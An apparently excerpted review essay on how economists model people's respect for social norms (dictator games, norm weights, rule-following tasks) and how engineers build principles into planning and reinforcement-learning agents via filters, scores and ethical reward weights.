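The formula is worse at explaining why people compromise. In the giving game, 46% of dictators gave between $1 and $4. Nobody who maximises this utility should do that, because one of the two extremes always gives more utility. Krupka and Weber explain these choices by assuming that people choose partly at random but are more likely to pick better options. Another solution is a penalty that grows faster than the violation. For example, if the penalty is the norm weight times the square of the amount kept above 5, a person with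 a weight of 0.1 keeps all 10 units, one with 0.25 keeps 7 and one with 0.5 keeps 6.

### Fairness without norms

An older and very influential explanation of generosity doesn't mention norms at all. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike unequal payoffs. For two people, their utility function is

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the other is behind)

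where β is less than 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A dictator who keeps all 10 units gets 10 − 10β, and one who splits equally gets 5, so anyone with β above 0.5 splits.

The α term explains why people turn down money. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder with an α of 1 who accepts 3 out of 10 ends up 4 behind the proposer, for a utility of 3 − 4 = −1, and so does better by rejecting, which gives 0. Fehr and Schmidt could use the same model to explain why people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not in one-to-one bargaining, and why some pay to punish free riders.

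But a utility function that depends only on payoffs has to treat giving $2 and taking $3 alike if both leave the dictator with $8 and the recipient with $2. It also has trouble explaining how people respond to other small changes in the game. The economist John List let some dictators take $1 from the recipient as well as give. Far fewer people shared equally, although the equal split was still available and paid the same. Krupka and Weber's raters scored keeping the whole sum at −0.75 in the ordinary version and only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken more. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with $10 without the recipient ever learning of the game. Most did, and average giving fell by about half. Raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying and keeping everything at −0.82, though the payoffs are identical.

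These successes depend on collecting new ratings for each situation. The norm weight was also less steady than the ratings suggested. In List's game, which used $5 instead of $10, people would give up only about $2.67 to move from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one. The difference from the other experiments wasn't statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people judge the money they give up by complying relative to the amount at stake. Weights taken from the $10 games also predicted too much fairness in the $5 game.

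### Waiting at a red light

Krupka and Weber estimated an average norm weight for a group. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) set out to measure each person's weight in a task where nobody else's money was involved. At Maastricht University, they had 600 people walk a stick figure across a screen past five red lights, which each turned green after five seconds. Participants started with €8 and lost €0.08 for every second they took, so waiting at all five lights cost €2. They could walk through a red light without punishment. The instructions said only that "the rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green."

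Of the people who read that sentence, 62.5% waited at every light. When the experimenters left it out and only explained how the lights worked, 12.5% did. In a model such as Fehr and Schmidt's, people have no reason to wait, since waiting benefits nobody. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov therefore used waiting time as a proxy for the norm weight and tested whether it predicted behaviour in four games.

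The clearest result came from a public goods game. Four people each received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid half a token to each member, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each individual earned the most by contributing nothing. The experimenters had secretly grouped people by waiting time. Patient and impatient groups both began by contributing 58% of their tokens, but by the last round the patient groups were contributing 64% and the impatient ones 29%.

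In unsorted groups, though, a person's waiting time did not predict how much they gave. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think this is because the norm in this game is to contribute as long as the others do, so a person who cares a lot about the norm stops contributing when surrounded by people who don't. The data offer some support for this, since people who had waited longer responded more to others' contributions, but the effect was only marginally significant.

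The other games gave weaker results:

- In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Patient receivers returned more, though again the evidence was marginal. Patient senders did not send more.
- In the dictator game, the correlation between waiting and giving was 0.19 among 67 dictators, just short of the usual standard of significance. The most patient tenth gave nearly twice as much as the least patient tenth, but that compares seven people with seven.
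- In the ultimatum game, waiting time was not significantly correlated with either the offers people made or the lowest offer they would accept. Only the extremes differed: the seven most patient responders wanted at least €5 of €16 on average, and the seven least patient €2.

The theory predicts some of these null results. A proposer who cares nothing for fairness still has to make a decent offer if the responder might reject a poor one, and proposers offered 43% of the money on average, while dictators gave 25%. Only the dictator game involves no strategy, and the correlation in that game was small. The measure was also crude. Well over half of the participants obeyed at every light, so many people in the "rule-breaking" groups had not broken the rule.

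### How stable is a norm weight?

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), in *A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms*, replaced the traffic lights with two buckets. Participants earn 10 cents for each ball they put in the yellow bucket and 5 cents for each ball they put in the blue one, but the rule is to use the blue one. The distribution of choices was similar across the five countries tested (1,090 people), with one cluster putting every ball in the blue bucket and another putting every ball in the yellow one. The new task predicted giving in the dictator game better than the traffic-light task had, with an overall correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.51 in the United States and 0.42 in the Netherlands but only 0.06 in Canada, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap.

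The whole approach assumes that how much people care about a norm is independent of what they think it says, and the same paper tested this. All 88 American and Canadian participants agreed that an equal split was best and keeping everything was bad. But those who had more often broken the bucket rule judged selfish divisions less harshly, so they were a little like both Ann and Ben. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that they may have been excusing themselves.

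Having something at stake doesn't seem to be enough to produce this leniency. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings from dictators, recipients and bystanders and found that they did not depend on the rater's role. Ratings do depend on which group the raters have in mind. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, had people rate acts such as arriving late, and paired them with someone from either their university or their country of birth. According to Krupka and Weber's earlier account, foreign-born students gave different ratings when trying to match Americans than when trying to match people from home. Apparently, one person can keep track of two norms and apply the one that fits the group.

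*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports the largest test so far, which used a simplified traffic-light task and several variations with 14,034 people online. Obeying the rule cost participants more than half of their money, but 70% still obeyed. The share was 58% when participants first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them.

When the researchers asked people what they would do if various shares of others disapproved of rule-breaking, 19% said they would obey in every case and 29% said they would break the rule in every case. For many of the rest, the choice depended on how many others disapproved. Average compliance rose from 35% when hardly anyone disapproved to 56% when nearly everyone did. Watching real people break the rule lowered compliance, but 55% still obeyed after seeing all six others break it.

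This makes it hard to treat the norm weight as a fixed fact about a person. Seeing others break a rule could lower the weight or change the appropriateness score. In a further test with 490 people, those who had seen others break the rule rated breaking it as less inappropriate, while their rating of obedience stayed the same. This suggests that a change in the score explains at least part of the effect.

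In another version, breaking the rule harmed others by cancelling a $1 donation to the Red Cross, and compliance rose only from 55% to 61%. A 10% chance of losing all the money for breaking the rule made almost no difference, but a 90% chance raised compliance to 78%.

### Where the ratings come from

If researchers can only learn the appropriateness scores by asking people, the model can fit almost any behaviour, because a surprising choice can always be explained by an unusual norm. Two theories try to predict the scores instead.

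Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021), in *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, start from the complaints that people could make about an outcome. For each person, they take every other possible outcome that would have been better for that person and add up how much better each would have been. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the smallest total across all people.

Suppose a dictator divides $10 in whole dollars. If the dictator keeps everything, the recipient could have had $1 more, $2 more and so on up to $10 more, which adds up to 55. The dictator could not have had more, so adds nothing to the total. If they split equally, each could have had between $1 and $5 more, which adds up to 15 each and 30 in total, the lowest of any split. If the dictator can also take $1 of the recipient's own money, taking it gives a total of 66, while keeping the $10 gives 56 and is no longer the worst option.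 When the totals are rescaled so that the best option scores +1 and the worst −1, keeping everything rises from −1 to −0.33. Krupka and Weber's raters moved in the same direction in List's game. But when taking is allowed, this arithmetic also scores a $6–$4 split the same as an equal one, and the raters still thought the equal split was best.

*On Injunctive Norms* (Juan-Bartroli, 2025) scores an act as more appropriate the better off a person would be if everybody chose it. In a prisoner's dilemma, people are better off if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, so cooperating scores higher. For unequal roles like those in the dictator game, people imagine that they don't yet know which role they will have. A person who puts weight κ on this hypothetical payoff and 1 − κ on their actual payoff behaves like someone with a norm weight of κ/(1 − κ), so a κ of three quarters corresponds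 to a norm weight of 3.

In a laboratory test, Juan-Bartroli's theory correctly predicted how ratings change when the dictator gets the option to take, and when the recipient has earned the money. It wrongly predicted that raters would think a dictator who had done more of the work should keep more; they still favoured an equal split. Raters also approved of contributing to a common pot even when the contribution wasted money overall. Juan-Bartroli gets closer to the ratings by adding a direct concern for other people's payoffs, but this makes the theory less simple.

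In their basic forms, both theories also give the same score to keeping all $10 and giving all $10 away, since each leaves one person with everything. Krupka and Weber's raters scored keeping it all at −0.80 and giving it all away at +0.18. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov can adjust for such cases by giving some people's complaints more weight than others', but that requires deciding whose complaints count for more, and they expect much real disagreement about norms to be about that decision.

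### Sen's objection

In all of these models, people comply with a norm because complying gives them more utility. Sen (1977) had already argued in *Rational Fools* that this misdescribes some moral action. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that his argument depends on the distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment, which underlies his three rankings. You act from sympathy if a neighbour's poverty makes you miserable and you help partly to feel better. If you help because you think it would be wrong not to, and expect to be worse off even after counting your feelings, you act from commitment. Economists can accommodate sympathy fairly easily by letting the neighbour's welfare affect yours, but commitment is harder because you no longer choose what is best for you.

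Sen thought a single ranking of options was not enough to describe such a person. He proposed that people also rank their rankings, and called the result a meta-ranking. Imagine a dictator with $10 who gives away $2. She ranks keeping everything first by self-interest, giving $2 first by sympathy, and an equal split first by morality. She acts on her sympathy but thinks it would be better to act on her moral ranking. A second dictator also gives $2 and is content with that. The two may have the same norm weight, but their meta-rankings differ. If someone offered them a binding pledge to split the next ten sums equally, the first might sign it and the second would not.

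Defenders of the norm-weight model can reply that it was meant only to describe behaviour. If somebody's choices are consistent, a function with a norm term can represent them, including the choice to sign a pledge, whatever the motive. Sen's writing is compatible with this reply. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him as saying that choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", and a weighted sum is one way to write down a compromise. He also says in *Rational Fools* that his main target was the assumption that people pursue self-interest in every act, which the norm-weight model gives up.

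The reply works as long as "utility" is not taken to mean a feeling. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov say that people "suffer" a disutility from breaking norms, which turns commitment back into a way of avoiding an unpleasant feeling. Some people probably do follow norms for that reason. *Why do people follow social norms?* (Gross and Vostroknutov, 2022) reviews evidence that people avoid situations that would tempt them to break a norm, and avoid finding out how their choices affect others. This makes more sense for someone who wants to avoid guilt than for someone who wants the other person to be treated fairly. Two such people could both share equally in every ordinary dictator game, but act differently if they could leave the game without the other person knowing.

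People committed to a norm may also not weigh it against their own gain at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legal norm replaces the reasons people would otherwise have weighed. Hoeft et al. (2025) draw on his account to suggest that when little is at stake, legal norms simplify decisions instead of adding another consideration. The people who put every ball in the blue bucket might have followed the rule without weighing it, or their norm weights might just have been high enough to make every ball worth the 5 cents. In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, obedience dropped from 70% to 58% when participants had to work out the cost of waiting. The drop may be partly due to people who had misunderstood the task, but it also suggests that some of those who obeyed without being asked about the cost may never have compared the rule with the money.

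## How do planning agents use a principle to choose a plan?

Engineers can build a planning agent to use a principle as a filter, which removes plans before the agent ranks the rest, or as a score, which counts for or against each plan and is weighed against the agent's other aims. A delivery robot that uses privacy as a filter never cuts through a neighbour's garden, whereas one that scores privacy does so whenever the shortcut saves enough time. An agent can also use both, since a filter often leaves several plans to choose from.

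### Pulling a lever, pushing a man

The simplest filter checks each action separately, but this can rule out good plans. A utilitarian agent that could never take a step that made things worse, for instance, could not spend money now to earn more later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, therefore define tests for whole plans. Their planner describes the world as a set of facts, such as "the lever points left". The designer gives every fact and every action a number, which is negative if it is morally bad, and the utility of an outcome is the sum for all the facts that hold at the end. They define five tests:

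- A plan passes the deontological test if none of its actions has a negative number, whatever the plan leads to.
- It passes the utilitarian test if the agent could not reach any outcome with a higher utility.
- It passes the do-no-harm test if leaving out some of its actions would not have prevented any of the bad facts in its outcome.
- It passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test if no bad fact in its outcome is a means to the agent's goal.
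- It passes the double-effect test if it passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, aims at something good and at nothing bad, and has an outcome with a utility above zero.

Lindner and colleagues apply these to two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. Each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1, so in both cases acting has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing has 1 − 5 = −4.

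| Test | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | passes | fails |
| Utilitarian | passes | passes |
| Do no harm | fails | fails |
| Do no instrumental harm | passes | fails |
| Double effect | passes | fails |

In both cases, doing nothing fails the utilitarian test. It passes the do-no-harm test even though five people die, because an empty plan has no actions to leave out.

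To find out whether a harm is a means, the planner deletes the harm from the plan's effects and checks whether the plan still reaches its goal. If pulling the lever did not result in the one man's death, the five would still survive, so his death is a side effect. But if the push did not leave the big man dead on the track, the trolley would hit the five, so his death is a means. The check takes longer when several steps have the same effect. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, deleting either one's effect leaves the room lit, so the planner has to try deleting every combination of these effects. With 30 such steps, there are over a billion combinations.

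In the worst case, every known method for the do-no-harm, instrumental-harm and double-effect tests takes exponential time. The deontological test only requires reading the plan once. The utilitarian test is probably the hardest, because the planner must check that no other plan has a better outcome.

Many of these verdicts depend on the numbers the designer entered. Pushing fails the deontological test because Lindner and colleagues gave it a value of −1, while they gave pulling the lever 0. An engineer who thinks it is wrong in itself to steer a trolley towards someone would give both actions −1, and a robot with the same test would then not pull the lever.

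### The robot in the burning building

A filter can also rule out every plan. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues imagine a robot in a building where a fire has just started. It can evacuate the employees, put out the fire or call the fire department, in any order. The employees will get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and the damage to the building grows the longer the fire burns.

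One of their principles, harm avoidance, forbids any plan that ends with a harm, unless every plan ends with that harm. It permits the five plans that start with evacuation if only injuries count as harm, and the five that start with putting out the fire if only fire damage counts. If both count, it permits no plan, because each harm is avoidable but no plan avoids both. Another principle permits only plans that leave things better than they were at the start. It rules out every plan even when only injuries count, because nobody is hurt when the fire starts.

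Oddly, the exception for unavoidable harm can give a less capable robot more options. A robot that could not put out fires would be permitted to evacuate the building because it would have no way to prevent the damage, while a more capable robot with the same principle has no permitted plan.

Limarga and colleagues get a sensible answer by applying their utilitarian principle twice. They first keep the plans that are best for the employees, then choose from those the plans that are best for the building, so the robot evacuates everyone and then puts out the fire. This method gives people lexical priority over buildings, which causes no trouble here because the robot knows what each plan will do.

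Value weights can also work as filters. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* treats an agent's weight for a value as a minimum that an outcome has to reach. Someone who cares little about taste will drink any coffee, while someone who cares a lot will refuse a bad cup, however cheap it is. If the weights were used to calculate a score instead, a low enough price could make up for the taste. Two people with different minimums will still accept the same cups if no available cup's taste falls between those minimums.

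### Who counts in a traffic jam?

Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, use filters when an agent can't be sure what its actions will lead to. Their agent looks for a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every situation, and picks the one that is best for its own task among those that satisfy a moral principle. Keeping the principle separate from the task lets them guarantee compliance, which they say is impossible if a designer combines the two into a single reward.

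Let Vᵢ be the expected value of the future for person i, and let τ (tau) be a tolerance that the designer chooses. The two main principles are:

Golden Rule: in every situation and for every person i, Vᵢ(before the action) − Vᵢ(after the action) ≤ τ

Act utilitarianism: in every situation, the sum of Vᵢ(after the action) over all persons is within τ of the highest sum that any action would give

Suppose that letting a car merge in front of you saves its driver three minutes and costs each driver behind you one minute, while driving on changes nothing for anyone else. Act utilitarianism with zero tolerance requires you to let the car in if you count two drivers behind you, because that saves a minute overall, and to drive on if you count four, because letting it in would then cost a minute overall. The Golden Rule with a tolerance of one minute permits you to let the car in however many drivers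 are behind you, because nobody loses more than a minute.

The result under act utilitarianism therefore depends on whom the agent counts, a group philosophers call the moral community. Nashed and colleagues count the other vehicles within a certain distance. They acknowledge that cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers, emergency vehicles and even businesses that depend on the road could reasonably be included too. Designers who never list anyone still make this choice implicitly. For instance, a duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may neglect a cyclist or someone unloading a van.

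In their simulation, two lanes of cars merge into one. A car receives a penalty of one unit for every time step before it gets through, and a car with the right of way can either let another car in or drive on. Without a moral principle, it always drives on. Under act utilitarianism, it always lets the other car in if the tolerance is below 1.8, sometimes does between 1.8 and 3.8, and never does above that. Under the Golden Rule, it sometimes lets cars in if the tolerance is below 0.48 and never does otherwise. When the researchers added a risk of accidents, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule at tolerances below 0.5. They consider this an advantage because designers must then ask whether they should be using an autonomous system at all.

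When Nashed and colleagues replaced the car's predictions of how its moves would affect others with uniform guesses, the principles had no effect on its behaviour. The car always drove on, even with zero tolerance. To act on such principles, an agent must be able to tell how its possible actions differ in their effects on other people.

They also measure how much an agent loses by following a principle. The "price of morality" is the largest difference, across all situations, between what the agent could expect under its best policy and under its best permitted policy. If obeying doesn't delay a car in most situations but delays it by two time steps in one of them, the price is 2. Relaxing the principle doesn't always lower the price. In one case, a higher tolerance improved the car's results without changing the price, because the improvement came outside the situation with the largest loss.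 The price also differs from a norm weight, which limits how much an agent will give up, whereas an agent with a filter accepts the full loss, however large.

### Choosing a dinner

An agent that scores its plans rules none of them out, but it prefers some to others. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, applies this to a robot that arranges meals for an elderly person. The robot is a belief-desire-intention agent, which means it has beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of ready-made plans to choose from. The plans have labels that give their effects on the user's values. For example, eating pizza lowers health by 5, while a frozen meal raises it by 10.

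The robot scores the whole plan, not just the food. If it chooses the local pizzeria, the user can walk there in good weather, which adds 4 to health, but has to drive in bad weather. With a 50% chance of good weather, the expected gain from walking is 2, so the total expected effect on health of going out for pizza is −3.

The importance of a value can change from day to day:

importance = salience × f(target − current level)

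Salience is how relevant the value is to the task, and the function f determines how quickly a gap between the target and the current level becomes urgent. The current level falls over time unless something raises it. A user who has eaten pizza all week is probably far below the target for health, so health matters more tonight than it did on Monday. Two robots with identical programs can recommend different dinners because their users ate differently last week.

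### Frank, Harold and Times Square

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo et al., 2020) gives each person a software agent that also considers other people's values. In its main example, a student named Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised to let his mother, Grace, know where he is, and he enjoys posting his location publicly. But his location would also reveal Harold's, and Harold values privacy. Frank's phone can share the location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

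For each value, the agent calculates how far each option falls short of the best one, scaled so that the worst option's shortfall equals the value's weight. For each option, it then finds the sum of the shortfalls and the largest single shortfall, rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. It picks the option with the lowest average. The weights are 2 for Frank's pleasure, 2 for his recognition, 1 for his security and 4 for Harold's privacy. The table leaves out four other values, on which all three options score the same.

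| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | Result, privacy weight 4 | Result, privacy weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.00** |
| Common friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Only Grace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | **0.17** | 1.00 |

When the weight on Harold's privacy is 4, the agent tells only Grace. If we lower the weight to 1 and keep the facts, the options and the scores for each value the same, the agent tells everyone.

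The agent's choice also depends on how the designer weights the total shortfall against the largest single one. Telling everyone has a total shortfall of 4.5, slightly better than the 5 for telling only Grace. But 4 of those 4.5 units fall on Harold's privacy, whereas no single shortfall from telling Grace is greater than 2. If the designer gave the total more than three quarters of the weight instead of half, the agent would tell everyone, even with Harold's privacy at 4. The method also assumes that Frank's pleasure and Harold's privacy can be measured on the same scale.

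To test the design, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about privacy and simulated a society of 580 agents with the students' preferences. They compared Elessar with agents that considered only their own user, always shared as little as possible, or followed the majority. Average utility was 1.305 with Elessar and 1.276 with majority rule, the best of the alternatives. The difference was much larger for the worst-off person in each interaction, whose utility averaged −0.568 with Elessar and −1.138 with the best alternative. In a society where most people cared little about privacy, majority rule had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but the worst-off still did better with Elessar. Some of this advantage follows from the setup, because the formula penalises large shortfalls and the researchers chose the utilities themselves.

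Sometimes a change in circumstances makes the weights irrelevant. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a buyer who values both frugality and quality, choosing between a flimsy plastic table for $100 and a sturdy wooden one for $200. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, that table is better for quality and no worse for frugality. Two buyers who disagreed at the old price would then both choose the wooden table.

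### Ranking plans without adding up numbers

Just 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million possible options, which are hard to rank one by one. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) discusses several shorter ways to write down an ethical ranking. Hard constraints suit deontology. An act is permissible if it satisfies all of them and obligatory if it is the only act that does. Weighted constraints, which assign penalties and add them up, suit utilitarianism. Fuzzy constraints rate an option by its worst feature, so strengths elsewhere can't compensate for a serious violation.

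Another proposal is to use conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which need no numbers. A CP-net consists of statements such as "if we serve meat, I prefer red wine to white", each of which applies when everything else is equal. CP-nets can represent moral judgments that depend on context, but they can't represent every possible ranking. Working out which of two options is better can also take too long in an emergency. And a small change to a CP-net can reverse the order of many pairs of options, so two agents that agree on almost every statement may still rank their plans very differently.

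Another approach lets the agent argue with itself. In Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, promoting a value gives the agent an argument for a plan, and demoting a value gives it an argument against. When two arguments conflict, the one that rests on the more important value wins. Their example is a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy and can take one of three routes:

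- The first goes through the neighbour's garden, which violates the neighbour's privacy.
- The second respects privacy, but the robot crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which is unsafe.
- The third respects privacy and is safe, but the robot has to step in water, which could damage it.

The robot ranks safety first, its own condition second and privacy third, so it takes the third route. If we swap safety and its own condition, the argument against getting wet beats every argument for the third route. The argument against the unsafe crossing still beats the privacy argument for the second route, and the first route has no argument in its favour, so the robot can't justify any plan. With a weighted sum, some plan would always have the highest score or tie for it.

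### An agent that comes up with its own plans

In the designs described so far, a person writes the plans or the actions that make them up. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose goals. Its agent, ValuePlanner, operates in a simulated home without instructions. The agent's "persona" is a set of weights for seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and keeping the home in order. The language model proposes a sequence of subgoals that should produce the largest weighted gain, then criticises and revises its proposal. A conventional planner works out the actions needed for each subgoal or reports that the subgoal is impossible.

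Across ten scenarios, ValuePlanner's average value gain was 17.1, while the best of four other language-model agents reached 11.9. Much of the advantage seems to come from revising plans after criticism, since the gain was 12.4 without criticism and 14.6 with two rounds. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the search for a plan.

To test whether the agent's behaviour revealed its persona, an evaluator also inferred the ranking of the weights from its actions, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. ValuePlanner scored 0.80 and the simplest alternative scored 0.81, so ValuePlanner's priorities were no easier to recognise even though it achieved more of what it valued.

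A language model judged the plans on both measures. In a small study with 13 participants, people mostly agreed with the model about which plan did better, which makes the value gains more credible. The results provide little evidence about social principles, though, because the simulated home has only one resident, so the agent never has to weigh its own pleasure against another person's claim. Zhang and colleagues left out values such as power and universalism for the same reason, and merged caring for others with following rules into a single value, stewardship of the home.

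### Should a principle supply goals instead?

David, Sichman and Coelho (1999), in *On being responsible*, argue that social principles don't belong on a utility scale. They were responding to a proposed rule that an agent may act if the joint benefit exceeds the joint loss. *Socially Rational Agents* defends a similar view, in which agents balance their own needs against those of the group. David and colleagues reply that agents act to achieve goals, and that utility at most helps them choose how. They add that maximising utility takes too much computation, and that an agent with this aim built in can't set it aside when another goal matters more.

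Some proposed principles give agents new goals. An agent may adopt the goal of someone it depends on, or any goal of another agent that it could achieve with one of its own actions. It may also do something just because another agent wants it to. A responsible agent follows as many of these principles as its resources allow.

This runs into trouble when Abe and Bert each need the same van on Saturday to keep a promise. Abe knows that Bert could deliver the piano if Abe gave him the van, so he may adopt Bert's goal, and Bert may adopt Abe's for the same reason. Both then have the same two goals, but there is still only one van. The principles only specify what they may do, not who should get the van. David and colleagues set such cases aside by assuming that agents' goals don't conflict, and leave the rest to further principles. Following as many principles as possible is also a form of scoring,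 since it gives each principle a weight of 1.

Planning toward a goal can also take a lot of computation. In the planning language that Lindner and colleagues use, determining whether any plan can reach a given goal is, in the worst case, about as hard as checking the utilitarian test.

But David and colleagues have a point about where plans come from, because a score can only rank the options an agent has already thought of. Frank's phone chooses from a fixed list of options that doesn't include asking Harold first, so it will never suggest that, however much weight it gives to Harold's privacy. A principle that produces goals could add that option. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, proposes agents of this kind, which represent desires, obligations and norms separately from the goals that arise from them. ValuePlanner also uses its values to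 generate subgoals, but then compares the results by score.

If Abe and Bert each adopted the other's goal, they might think of using the van to move the furniture in the morning and the piano in the afternoon. They would not have found that plan by ranking "Abe gets the van" against "Bert gets the van". But if each job takes all day, they still need a way to decide which job gets the van.

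## How do learning agents turn a principle into a reward?

A planning agent needs a description of what each action does. A reinforcement learner usually has no such description, so it has to find out by trying things. After each step it receives a reward, a number calculated from what has just happened by a formula that the designer wrote. Over many attempts, the learner estimates how much reward each action leads to in the long run, and it comes to prefer the actions with the highest estimates. The value of taking action a in situation s is

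Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.8, an agent would rather wait three steps for a reward of 10, which counts as 5.12, than take 5 now. It would not wait four steps, because the 10 would then count as only 4.1.

A designer who wants the agent to follow a principle usually adds a term to the reward:

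reward = individual reward + ethical weight × ethical reward

This resembles the formula economists use for players in dictator games and the weight they give to norms. But economists estimate that weight from people's behavior, while a designer has to choose it before anyone knows what behavior the agent will learn from it.

### How large must the ethical weight be?

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) calculates the weight on the ethical reward instead of guessing it. Its method, ethical embedding, extends one the same researchers published for single agents in 2021. The method starts by separating the individual reward from the ethical reward, which has a normative part that penalises violations and an evaluative part that rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if no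 other policy does better on either part. The method then looks for the smallest weight at which the only policies that maximise the combined reward are the ethical ones with the highest individual reward.

Suppose a selfish policy earns 10 with an ethical score of −1, and an ethical policy earns 7 with a score of 0. With an ethical weight of w, they are worth 10 − w and 7, so the agent prefers the ethical policy only if w is greater than 3. A third policy that cheats slightly, earning 9.5 with a score of −0.5, is worth 9.5 − 0.5w, so the agent prefers the ethical policy to it only if w is greater than 5. Deterring the smaller violation takes a larger weight because it gains 2.5 over the ethical policy for half a unit of wrongdoing, while the selfish policy gains 3 for a whole unit.

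For the press officer, a large enough benefit could outweigh any finite penalty for lying. Ethical embedding avoids this by assuming a finite environment, where some policy has the highest gain per unit of wrongdoing and a penalty weight above that gain deters every violation. In this restricted setting, a designer can guarantee compliance with a single reward, which Nashed and colleagues thought impossible. But the guarantee covers only the environment the designer analysed. If the agent later finds a way to gain 6 per unit of wrongdoing, a weight of 5.1 is no longer enough.

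Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that if the designer sets an enormous weight to be safe, the agent may disregard its own objective and learn badly. The weight also has no moral meaning by itself. If the designer doubles all the ethical scores, the threshold in the two-policy example falls from 3 to 1.5 and the agent behaves the same. The method also needs at least one policy that is best on both parts of the ethical reward. There may be no such policy if an agent can rescue someone only by breaking a rule.

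### Two agents and a donation box

When several agents learn together, the reward from each agent's policy depends on what the others do. In an ethical equilibrium, every agent's policy is ethical given the policies of the rest. In a best-ethical equilibrium, each agent also gets as much individual reward as an ethical policy allows. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for a weight that makes such an equilibrium dominant, meaning that each agent's policy is its best choice whatever the others do. They calculate a sufficient weight for each agent, then use the largest one for all agents.

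An earlier workshop paper, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (2022), set a stricter goal. It required every Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy) to be best-ethical. The 2023 version requires only one dominant equilibrium that is best-ethical, so agents might still settle on a different outcome if some of their policies tie.

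The experiment has two agents gathering apples on a small grid. Each needs ten to survive, but one is faster and gets the apple whenever both reach it together. There is also a donation box. An agent's individual reward is +1 for each apple it gathers, −1 for each one it gives away and −1 for every step it spends with fewer than ten. The ethical reward is +0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for trying to take from the box when the agent already has enough. After training, the researchers ran 50 simulations with each size of box:

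| Box capacity | Ethical weight | Both survive | Slower agent's apples | Faster agent's apples | Apples in box | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | – | 40% | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 100% | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 100% | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 100% | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 0.08 |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when both agents have the same number of apples to 1 when one agent has them all. It falls as the box gets larger, but partly because more apples are in the box. The two agents hold 43 apples between them without the ethical reward and 27 with the largest box. Donating earns a reward whether or not anyone needs the apple, so the agents keep filling the box after both are safe, when a beneficent person would probably stop. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that an ethics expert supplies the reward for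 beneficence, and they don't claim to have found the right one. They acknowledge that their method would work just as well for a malicious designer.

The agents cooperate here without having the same utility function. They share an ethical reward and a weight, but each still counts only its own apples in the individual term. The method for calculating the weight assumes that the moral goal can be met even if only some agents act, as when one bystander can rescue a child from a pond. If everyone had to help, a large enough weight would still exist, but the method might not find it.

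### Ethical on average

A weighted sum gives the same score to an agent that kills one animal in each of ten games and an agent that kills ten in one game and none in the other nine. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studied this in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, the agent should not kill cows and other harmless creatures, although they are easy food. An agent with no ethical reward killed at least one in 95% of games.

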